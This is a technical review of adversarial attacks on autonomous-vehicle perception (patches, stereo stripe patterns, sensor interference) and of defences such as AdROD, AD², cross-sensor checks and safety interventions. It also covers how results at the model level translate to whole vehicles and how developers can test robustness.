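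Scoring the whole image also makes an attack on one object easy to miss. Suppose two models agree on all 20 objects in a street, and a patch then hides one pedestrian from the detector. The consistency score drops from 1 to 38/39, or 0.97, which is still above the clean average of 0.91. The team reports detecting a physical patch attack on traffic signs, but checking each object separately would suit single-object attacks better.

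### When a stop sign vanishes

An object normally leaves a camera's view gradually, by shrinking as it recedes, passing behind something or moving past the edge of the picture. A stop sign that is large and close in one frame and gone in the next suggests either a detector error or an attack.

AdROD has an on-demand mode that uses this signal. A Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and size from its earlier movement, tracks every object the ordinary detector finds. If an object disappears without first shrinking as expected, the filter keeps predicting its position. If the detector has not found the object again after three frames, the system treats the disappearance as an attack and starts its defence.

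This works because patches rarely work from every distance. In an outdoor test, a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch, starting 20 metres away. The patch had no effect until the camera was 12 metres away, when the filter was already tracking the sign. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all of them between 8 and 4 metres. If a patch works continuously from the moment the sign comes into view, there is no track to break, so the defence may never start.

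With the three-frame wait, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames, compared with 3.3% with a one-frame wait and 7.9% with a five-frame wait. But with a one-frame wait, almost every momentary detector error started the defence. False alarms matter less here than in most attack detectors, because the vehicle responds by running more detectors and does not have to brake.

An object's track can also reveal that its label is wrong. Sahu and colleagues cite *That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), which uses consistency over space and time to detect misclassified objects.

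### Ten random detectors

AdROD's defence generates a new set of detectors at random for every frame, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones the vehicle will use. It starts with an ordinary YOLO detector. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns a random vector $z$ into two thin matrices for each layer it changes. If Θ contains the layer's original weights, the new ones are

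$$\Theta' = \Theta + B(z)\,A(z).$$

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but the two matrices together have only 2,048 at the rank the team chose. This shrinks the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

The same random vector also determines how the program shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image, with a different order for each colour. Each generated detector is trained on images shuffled in its own way. The shuffling scrambles the fine detail of a patch. Training uses only clean images and adds a penalty if the generated detectors have similar weights.

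The table shows accuracy on clean images and the success rate of SysAdv, a patch attack on stop signs. The versions with generated detectors use ten of them.

| Version | Attack success | Clean mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLO | 72.8% | 56.2 |
| Ordinary YOLO with shuffled images | 83.4% | 13.2 |
| Diverse weights only, every detection kept | 61.3% | 54.4 |
| Shuffling only, every detection kept | 49.8% | 47.6 |
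| Both, every detection kept | 19.5% | 42.4 |
| Both, with selective fusion | 19.5% | 54.1 |

Diverse weights and shuffling work much better together than separately. Keeping every detection gives the best chance of recovering a hidden sign, but it also keeps the false detections of all ten detectors, which is why clean accuracy falls so far.

Selective fusion fixes most of this. It keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 50% and the ten predictions on which the detectors disagree most. A patch rarely hides a sign from all the detectors, so they tend to disagree about a sign under attack, while ordinary false detections are more consistent. The program then merges the result with the ordinary detector's output on the unshuffled image.

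The continuous mode is slow because it runs all ten detectors on every frame. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, it processes 5.4 frames a second, compared with 66.9 for ordinary YOLO. The on-demand mode is about as fast as ordinary YOLO when there is no attack. Under attack, it runs the generated detectors one at a time until it has recovered the missing objects, and averages 13.9 frames a second.

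### How well AdROD holds up

AdROD generalises better than adversarial training. Ten digital patch attacks on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars had success rates of 8.8% to 28.8% against AdROD's continuous mode. A YOLO model adversarially trained on stop signs did slightly better on stop signs, but two patches on people succeeded against it in 64.6% and 67.6% of frames. AdROD also gave the best protection against faint transparent overlays on stop signs, though every defence did badly against stronger overlays.

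Real-world results depend on the camera. In the outdoor test described above, the attack success rate was 2.5% with the continuous mode. In a third-party vehicle security challenge, a car drove at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera that made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with the continuous mode and 34.5% with the on-demand mode.

The team also tested an attacker who knows the whole system except the random vectors. This attacker generates sample detectors and designs one patch to work on all of them. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an attack designed only for ordinary YOLO. A version of the attack that also tried to reduce disagreement between the detectors was less successful.

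I don't think this settles how robust AdROD is. The 25.7% comes from an attacker who used two sample detectors. With ten detectors, which should represent the defence better, the success rate fell to 15.3%, and the patch's success against ordinary YOLO fell from 62.1% to 22.2%. The team attributes the drop to the greater difficulty of optimising a patch to hide a sign from more detectors, so the attack may have been too weak. A better optimiser might find a patch that works on most of the generated detectors, and keeping the random vectors secret would not help against such a patch.

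In simulation, a car travelling at 20 to 40 km/h had to stop at a sign with a SysAdv patch. It began to brake after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. With the continuous mode, the car missed no stops. With the on-demand mode, it missed none up to 35 km/h and very few at 40 km/h. With ordinary YOLO, it missed more than half the stops at 40 km/h, even against a patch that was slightly weaker because its brightness matched the surroundings more closely.

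These runs processed 20 frames a second, much faster than the continuous mode can run on the Jetson. When the team reduced the rate to 5 frames a second, the continuous mode still missed no stops, but the on-demand mode missed more at 40 km/h because it had fewer frames to establish a track.

AdROD protects only against attacks that hide or mislabel real objects or make their bounding boxes inaccurate. It does not address false objects, such as a projected pedestrian, and its methods for combining results work only with detectors that output bounding boxes.

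### Overlapping cameras

End-to-end driving models may not output boxes or tracks to compare, so Sahu and colleagues' detector, AD², checks the camera images directly. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer module compares the cameras and another compares the two moments. A final layer labels the input as clean or as one of the three attacks.

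The attacks were dangerous in simulation. A driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. Continuous blur lowered this score from 100 to 0.13 for a driving model called Transfuser, and from 74.24 to 1.47 for another called Interfuser. Blurring about two frames a second lowered Transfuser's score to 36. But differences between the milder attacks mean little, because all the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine runs with electromagnetic interference, which is better than it did without an attack.

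AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. It had trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, but on a different route. CyberDet, an earlier image-based detector, reached 98.1% accuracy, so AD²'s checks across cameras and over time may add only a little accuracy on this test.

Like the anomaly benchmarks, this test is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 1,780 clean samples could still raise about 120 an hour at the simulator's 20 frames a second.

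### Stripes that move an obstacle

Stereo cameras offer another kind of comparison, because they calculate distance from the small differences between two pictures. If an object appears $d$ pixels further left in one picture than in the other, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fb}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an obstacle 10 metres away has a shift of 8.4 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and gets a shift of 4.4 pixels, the obstacle appears to be 19 metres away. With a shift of 12.4 pixels, it appears to be less than 7 metres away.

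Repeating patterns make such mismatches likely because one stripe looks like the next. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to control how far away real obstacles appeared. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework.

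University of Florida researchers found that existing defences did not work and proposed a check based on similarity scores, which measure how well points in two pictures match. Ordinary texture usually has one clear best match, while a repeating pattern has several that are almost equally good. The university's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes two versions of the defence. For traditional matching software, the team added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, they changed the models themselves.

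This approach deals with the cause of the error, so it may also help when there is no attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that such patterns also occur naturally, such as on fences. Training on examples seems less promising. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that retrained models resisted the patterns used in training but still made substantial errors on new ones.

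If the software rejects a doubtful match, the vehicle still needs to know how far away the obstacle is. It can use earlier frames or another sensor.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

A printed patch can hide a parked car from a camera, but the car still reflects laser pulses and radar waves. If LiDAR and radar both report a large object where the camera model finds empty road, the disagreement is good reason to distrust the camera. To avoid it, an attacker has to fool several sensors at the same place and time.

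The closest test I have found uses a normal camera and an infrared camera, not LiDAR or radar. Pikoulis and colleagues ran a detector on each camera's images and combined the resulting boxes. With random noise added to the images in DroneVehicle, an aerial dataset, average precision over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95% was 20.34 for the normal camera, 27.45 for infrared and 28.38 for both. Combining them barely improved on infrared alone, and precision fell from 66.47% to 51.78% because the system kept boxes that only one camera supported.

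They also used a patch designed to work on both cameras at once. It suppressed detection in each camera and in the combined system, although the infrared camera was less affected. The experiment assumed every image was under attack, so it tested a fallback, not a way to detect attacks. The team lists attack detection as a next step.

A model that combines sensors does not necessarily check them against each other. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' stereo attack affected a model that uses both stereo images and LiDAR, even though LiDAR measures distance directly. A network can learn to rely mostly on one input, and it has no built-in mechanism for flagging a conflict with the other.

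LiDAR also needs protection. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes defences that check for physically inconsistent points or impossible occlusion patterns. For instance, a solid object should block the laser, so no points should appear directly behind it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, treats multi-sensor fusion as an emerging target.

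Comparing the camera with other sensors cannot reveal some attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection* notes that only the camera can read traffic signs or see the colour of a traffic light. If an attack makes the camera model read "Stop" as "Speed Limit 45", LiDAR can confirm that there is a sign at the junction, but that is consistent with either reading.

### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

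*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that noticing something is wrong with an image is closer in difficulty to working out the correct label than it seems.

A classifier that can also reject images is robust at distance ε on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn such a classifier into one that correctly labels every version within ε/2, without rejecting any.

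Suppose the new classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$ that is within ε/2 of $x$. It runs the original model and, if the model gives a label, uses that label. If the model rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the model accepts, and copies its label. There is always at least one, because $x$ itself is close enough and the model accepts it. Any accepted image $x'$ must also have the correct label, because

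$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

and the model gives no wrong labels within ε of $x$.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice because it would have to search an enormous number of images, but the result is still useful for checking claims about detection. If a detector's claimed robustness at ε implies a classifier far more robust at ε/2 than any known one, either the detector is a major breakthrough or the claim is wrong.

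Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available. For one detector, the claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was 75% at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of the 14 studies had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors completely.

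The check is not a disproof, because an extremely slow classifier could in principle be more robust than any practical one. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to explain the gap, since robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. The theory closely fits the results for certified defences. The best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

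The theorem is a reason to be cautious about the 99.9% AUC for disagreement between models at 16/255. The theorem covers classifiers, not models that output lists of boxes, and it requires a robust accuracy that an AUC alone does not give. But the best defended object detectors lose more than half their AP50 at 8/255, so near-perfect detection of every possible attack at twice that perturbation budget would be surprising.

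### What the theorem leaves open for physical attacks

The proof does not cover patches, because it needs a distance that obeys the inequality above. If one patch changes the left of an image and another changes the right, each altered image is one patch away from the original, but the two differ from each other in two places. The argument can be adapted to show that a detector robust to any two patches yields a slow classifier robust to any one. It does not give a comparable result for a detector robust to only one patch.

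Physical checks also give the defender information that the attacker may be unable to change. For example, a sticker may alter the camera image but not the LiDAR scan. Detecting the attack then does not require a breakthrough in image classification, because a classifier could also use the LiDAR scan to recognise the object. Strong results are therefore more plausible for cross-sensor checks than for a detector that uses only the altered image.

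Sahu and colleagues make a related argument about AD². They did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, and they consider such an attack difficult because it would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals in a noisy environment. This argument is reasonable for blur and interference, but it does not apply to their ghost-object attack, which changes the digital image directly and could include the detector in its optimisation. The patch that suppressed both the normal and the infrared camera also shows that a second sensor does not always constrain an attacker much.

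The response to an alarm can create another weakness. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely. If the car stops whenever the detector raises an alarm, an attacker can block a road by setting off the detector, without having to fool the perception model.

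## Do results on a model hold for a whole vehicle?

Results on a model often don't hold for a whole vehicle, and they can either overstate or understate an attack's effect. An attack that fools a model in most frames may have no effect on the car, while a false detection lasting less than a second can change what the car does. The best evidence comes from a test of sign-hiding attacks on four commercial cars, in which 28 of 30 combinations failed and the other two worked every time.

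### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

Several parts of a vehicle can stop an error in one frame from affecting the brakes or steering. Tracking software typically keeps an object for up to three seconds after the detector loses it. Some cars store a detected sign until they have driven past it. A map may already contain the sign, and radar or LiDAR may pick up an obstacle that the camera model misses. Finally, the planner may not react to the error.

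*Dynamic Deception* (2026) gives an example of the last case. In simulation, a pedestrian with an adversarial patch made a driving model detect more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car did not stop for a false sign in any run with a single pedestrian.

These protections have gaps. The 2025 doctoral thesis *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving* found that the modules that predict traffic and plan the path do not check whether the perception results they receive are valid. It describes an attack in which ordinary objects placed by the road disturb perception, leading to wrong predictions and then to dangerous plans.

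Even a test on the planner itself can mislead if it measures attack success rather than collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four end-to-end planners. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture had a 100% attack success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate. Averaged over many drives, an optimised physical patch led to a collision rate of 13.6%, compared with 38.4% when the attacker could change the pixels of each frame separately.

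### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods for hiding signs: RP2 (the method behind the 2017 stickers), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Three methods on two detectors gave six attacks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack and function.

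A driver took each car past each sign three times, and an attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successes were on the same car's stop-sign function. One of them used RP2, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original tests, so a commercial system can be easier to fool than a research model.

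The two averages measure slightly different things, because the older studies mostly counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches. Also, with only three runs, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63% (at 95% confidence), and one that succeeds every time could have a rate as low as 37%.

The cars drove at 5 mph for safety, which probably made the attacks look weaker. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, so it has many chances to detect the sign. At 30 mph it would take less than four seconds. The test also checked only what the dashboard displayed and did not measure whether any car would have braked.

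The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that stay in memory

To explain the low success rate, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, even after a minute. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorisation*, because the car deletes the sign from memory when it passes a certain place, not after a certain time.

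| Function | Attacks that succeeded | Stores a detected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop signs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limits | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limits | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limits | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memory can make an attack much harder, because hiding the sign most of the time is no longer enough. But memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed. No attack worked on Car 1, which had no such memory, and the only function that any attack defeated did have it. The attacks on Car 1 probably failed to transfer to its detector.

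Maps probably didn't help, because the team had put up the signs temporarily on a car park roof. Of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only the camera in their manuals and on their websites.

### Twenty frames

Suppose a car processes 20 frames as it approaches a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability 0.9. If the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. A car with spatial memory would therefore register the sign in 88% of approaches.

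The opposite happens with a false sign. If an attack produces one in each frame with a probability of 0.1, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 frames is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. A car that stores the first detection would then act on a sign that isn't there.

These figures are only an illustration, because real frames are correlated, like the false alarms in video. If all 20 frames gave the same result, the probabilities would be the same as for a single frame, 90% for hiding the sign and 10% for the false one. Real approaches lie between full independence and this case.

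Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. They divide the distance $d$ over which the model normally detects the sign into $n$ equal segments. In segment $i$, the attack hides the sign in a share $f_i$ of the frames, or produces a false sign in a share $g_i$. The car drives at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign. The system-level success rates for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for attacks that make a false sign appear (SysAA) are

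$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

The number of chances to store the sign is $d/(vt)$. With five chances and a 50% success rate in each segment, an attack that hides the sign succeeds in 3% of approaches, and an attack that shows a false sign succeeds in 97%.

RP2, for example, hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average in a white-box test outdoors. It was nearly perfect beyond 20 metres but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At 25 mph, if the car needs one second to store the sign, it has 2.7 chances to do so over 30 metres, and SysHA is 10.5%. If half a second is enough, SysHA falls to 1.1%. Wang and colleagues averaged over several speeds and storage times and got 6.6%. From frame level to system level, FTE likewise fell from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. In transfer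 tests between research models, SIB's system-level rate was 12.4% for its hiding attack and 64.2% for its false sign.

The formulas assume the chances are independent, which makes hiding look harder and false signs look easier than they are. They also ignore when the car detects the sign. A stop sign that stays hidden until the car is 10 metres away counts as a failed attack, but a car at 25 mph needs about 18 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.5 m/s².

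### What a better frame score is worth

The same per-frame improvement from a defence can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, and a defence lowers that to 70%. If the car gets 20 independent frames and remembers a sign it detects in any of them, its chance of missing the sign altogether drops from 12% to less than 0.1%. If the attack worked in only 50% of frames without the defence, the car would almost always register the sign anyway, so even a perfect defence would add very little.

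False signs are much harder to deal with. Lowering their rate from 10% to 5% of frames still leaves a 64% chance that one appears during the approach, and a rate of 1% leaves an 18% chance. A defence that recovers hidden objects by keeping more boxes, as ObjectSeeker does, could therefore reduce the safety of a car that remembers earlier detections if some of the extra boxes are false.

All of this applies to signs, which are stationary. The car can't store a pedestrian's position and rely on it a minute later, so it has to depend on ordinary tracking, which lasts a few seconds at most. An attack that hides a pedestrian in most frames may therefore be more dangerous than one that hides a sign equally often, and the reassuring result for commercial sign recognition should not be extended to pedestrians.

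### Counting crashes

A closed-loop test avoids these conversions by measuring what the vehicle does. AdROD's simulated stops are one of the few tests that count missed stops with and without a perception defence. Another simulator study, *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that a car with the study's two defences reliably detected attacked stop signs and stopped at a safe distance.

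The most detailed test covers safeguards outside the perception model. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and had it approach a slower car at 50 mph. They changed the model's outputs by amounts that earlier patch attacks had achieved, rather than printing or rendering patches. These changes added up to 38 metres to the estimated distance of the car ahead or a 3% error to the curve that OpenPilot planned to follow. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the percentage of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented.

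| Safeguards | Distance error | Steering error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19.17 | 40.00 | 25.83 |
| Emergency braking with its own data | 100 | 40.83 | 41.67 |
| Driver | 40.00 | 48.33 | 69.17 |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45.00 | 45.83 | 38.33 |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own data | 100 | 53.33 | 51.67 |
| Learned backup controller | 32.50 | 40.00 | 23.08 |

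The first two rows show why an independent sensor matters. Emergency braking calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the car ahead is 18 metres away and travelling 20 mph slower, that time is 2.0 seconds, and the system brakes fully. If 38 metres are added to that distance, the system calculates 6.3 seconds and does not brake, because the first threshold at 50 mph is 5.9 seconds.

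However, the perfect score depends on the simulated emergency brake receiving correct data from a source that the attack could not affect. A real radar would sometimes miss the car or report it late.

Combining safeguards did not always help. When both errors occurred, a driver prevented 69.17% of accidents alone, but only 51.67% with the command limits and emergency braking added. Chen and colleagues blame emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. But it cannot be the only cause, because the driver did even worse with the command limits alone (38.33%). Under distance errors, the learned controller prevented nearly all collisions with the car ahead, but in 65.83% of runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

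These tests simulated the driver with a set of rules and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, the driver prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by steering errors, and with 3.5 seconds only 40%. OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, 10 of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop, so these safeguards are useful even when there is no attack.

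### A tenth of a second

A perception system that processes ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for each one, and a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. At 20 frames a second, it has 50 milliseconds. A defence can use only part of that time, because the same computer usually also has to track objects, predict traffic and plan the path.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) compares how much delay two defences add. LGS smoothing adds about 10 milliseconds per frame and fits into a system that runs 20 times a second. DiffPure, a form of diffusion repair, takes about 200 milliseconds. With enough hardware, a car could repair four frames in parallel and keep up with the camera, but every result would still be 200 milliseconds old, and a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time. LGS, however, did not fully suppress the patches in the study, which still had gradients 10.3 times as strong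 as those of their surroundings after smoothing.

Running time is a larger problem for certified defences. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) raised the share of sign images that a masking defence could certify from 4.8% to 60.0% for one classifier, but the evaluation used 666 passes through the network for each image. Finishing them all within 100 milliseconds would leave only 0.15 milliseconds for each pass. Some passes may be needed only for the proof and not while driving, but the classifier also handles only one cropped sign at a time.

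Small vehicles have even less computing capacity. *RACF* (2026) tested a method for correcting distance errors on a model car that had to stop at signs. The car's computer was too limited to run the method, so a server ran it over a local network. A road vehicle could hardly depend on such a connection for braking.

Spatial memory may make slow defences more practical for signs. If a defence runs on 4 of the 20 frames and recovers a hidden sign in 80% of those, the car has a 99.8% chance of registering the sign, again assuming independent frames. For a pedestrian stepping into the road, however, running the defence on every fifth frame could delay detection by up to 0.4 seconds at 10 frames a second.

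### What official records show

Perception also fails on public roads without an attacker. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its preliminary investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) and opened an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must pay attention and be ready to take over. It includes software meant to detect when poor visibility degrades the camera images. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as this software failing to detect such conditions and warn the driver appropriately.

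According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), NHTSA's analysis of FSD covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA was also looking into six more crashes. The conditions were common, such as glare and dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise the poor visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that updated software might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

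Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as saying that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still described the failure as potential, and the investigation is not a finding of a defect.

An anomaly detector has a similar task when it faces a covariate corner case, in which the whole image looks different. The benchmarks in earlier sections measure how many pixels or images a detector flags correctly, but on the road a correct alarm can still be useless if it comes half a second before the crash.

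Other official cases show that good perception does not guarantee safe driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses. In its filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo said the sensors remained fully functional. The software could decide that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate.

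The cause is less clear in a 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles, some of which had driven past ramp-closure signs into motorway roadworks. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents and says Waymo planned to improve how the cars detect and avoid such areas. The cars may have failed to recognise the closures, or recognised them and planned badly. A better detector would fix only the first problem, which is a perception failure.

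### Slow down, stop or hand over

After an alarm, a vehicle can slow down, stop or hand control to a driver. Slowing down is usually the mildest response, and it gives the car more time to collect evidence and makes a collision less severe. But hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, and slowing may not be enough. In April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle entered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down, but then fail to stop.

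A car that stops to avoid a danger ahead can create a new one for traffic behind it. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Florida before which a Tesla had been standing in a live motorway lane. The police could not say why. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged. Nothing links the stop to an alarm or an attack, but the case shows the risk of being stationary on a fast road.

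Handing over control works only if a driver is ready to take it, and a robotaxi has no driver. Chen and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 70 metres. The FSD crashes suggest that the warning may leave the driver less time than that.

The right response to an alarm depends on the road, the speed and how reliable the alarm is. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) includes a system called REACT that selects a response to an intrusion by weighing costs and impact. A detector that gives several false alarms an hour might reasonably trigger a slightly longer following distance, but not an emergency stop. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is often safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty, possibly with the same cameras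 that set off the alarm.

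## How could a developer show that the defences are good enough?

Road mileage can show that a car rarely injures anyone in ordinary traffic, but it is almost useless for showing that the car can withstand attacks. To test that, a developer needs skilled people to try to defeat the defence. The main vehicle-safety rules set no minimum robustness score, so the developer also has to argue that the test results are good enough.

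### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a car fails at a rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-\lambda)^n$, or about $e^{-\lambda n}$. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record is evidence, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below λ. The distance needed is therefore

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

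Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It applies to frames as well as miles, and it gave the earlier limit on an anomaly detector's false alarms.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that driverless cars would need about 275 million failure-free miles to show a fatality rate no worse than that. The table shows how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The same formula gives the figures for injuries and crashes.

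| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths during the test. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Measuring a fatality rate of 1.09 to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is no higher, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. A developer could accept less certainty, and Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. That would lower the 275 million to about 64 million.

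These distances are less unrealistic now than in 2016. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about eight months. But the fleets belong to different companies with different software, so their miles can't simply be added together. The same is true of the miles one fleet drives before and after a major software update. Most of these miles are also driven after release, so they can't be used to justify the decision to release.

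Enough miles have already been driven to provide useful evidence about injuries. Waymo reports 544 fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 119 crashes instead of 663. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, its figures imply about three instead of 38. Differences this large are not due to chance, but the comparison is Waymo's own and depends on a fair choice of human benchmark.

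### Miles without an attacker

The rule of three assumes that future miles will resemble the past ones. To see what happens when somebody starts attacking the cars, write the crash rate per mile as

$$r = r_0 + a\,s,$$

where $r_0$ is the rate without attacks, $a$ is the number of attacks a car encounters per mile, and $s$ is the chance that an attack causes a crash.

If nobody attacks the fleet during its first 275 million miles, $a$ is zero and the record is the same whether $s$ is 0 or 100%. Suppose somebody then publishes a pattern that works, and one mile in a million comes to include an altered sign. If $s$ is 10%, attacks add ten crashes per 100 million miles, and nobody could have predicted them from the earlier record.

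The developer can't estimate $a$ from past driving, because it depends on other people's decisions, and people are more likely to attack if attacks work. Carrying out the attacks under controlled conditions does allow the developer to measure $s$.

### Testing against a capable attacker

The test has to start from a threat model specific enough to check. For example, it could specify that the attacker has the model's weights, can put a printed pattern up to half a metre wide on or beside a stop sign, and wants the car to drive through the junction. "Robust to patches" is too vague. The developer should also list the attacks that the threat model leaves out, such as projected images and stickers on the lens, so that nobody assumes the result covers them.

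The testers then need to know how the defence works and have time to design attacks against it. As the re-evaluation of AARD showed, a respectable score may only mean that the attack was badly tuned. A simple way to check is to raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can change every pixel completely. The attacker could then replace the street with a plain grey image, so the detector's score should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly.

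A developer who tests several attacks should count a junction as defended only if all of them fail there. Suppose one pattern defeats the defence at 20% of junctions and another at a different 20%. The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try both in a simulator first will use whichever works at each junction and succeed at 40%.

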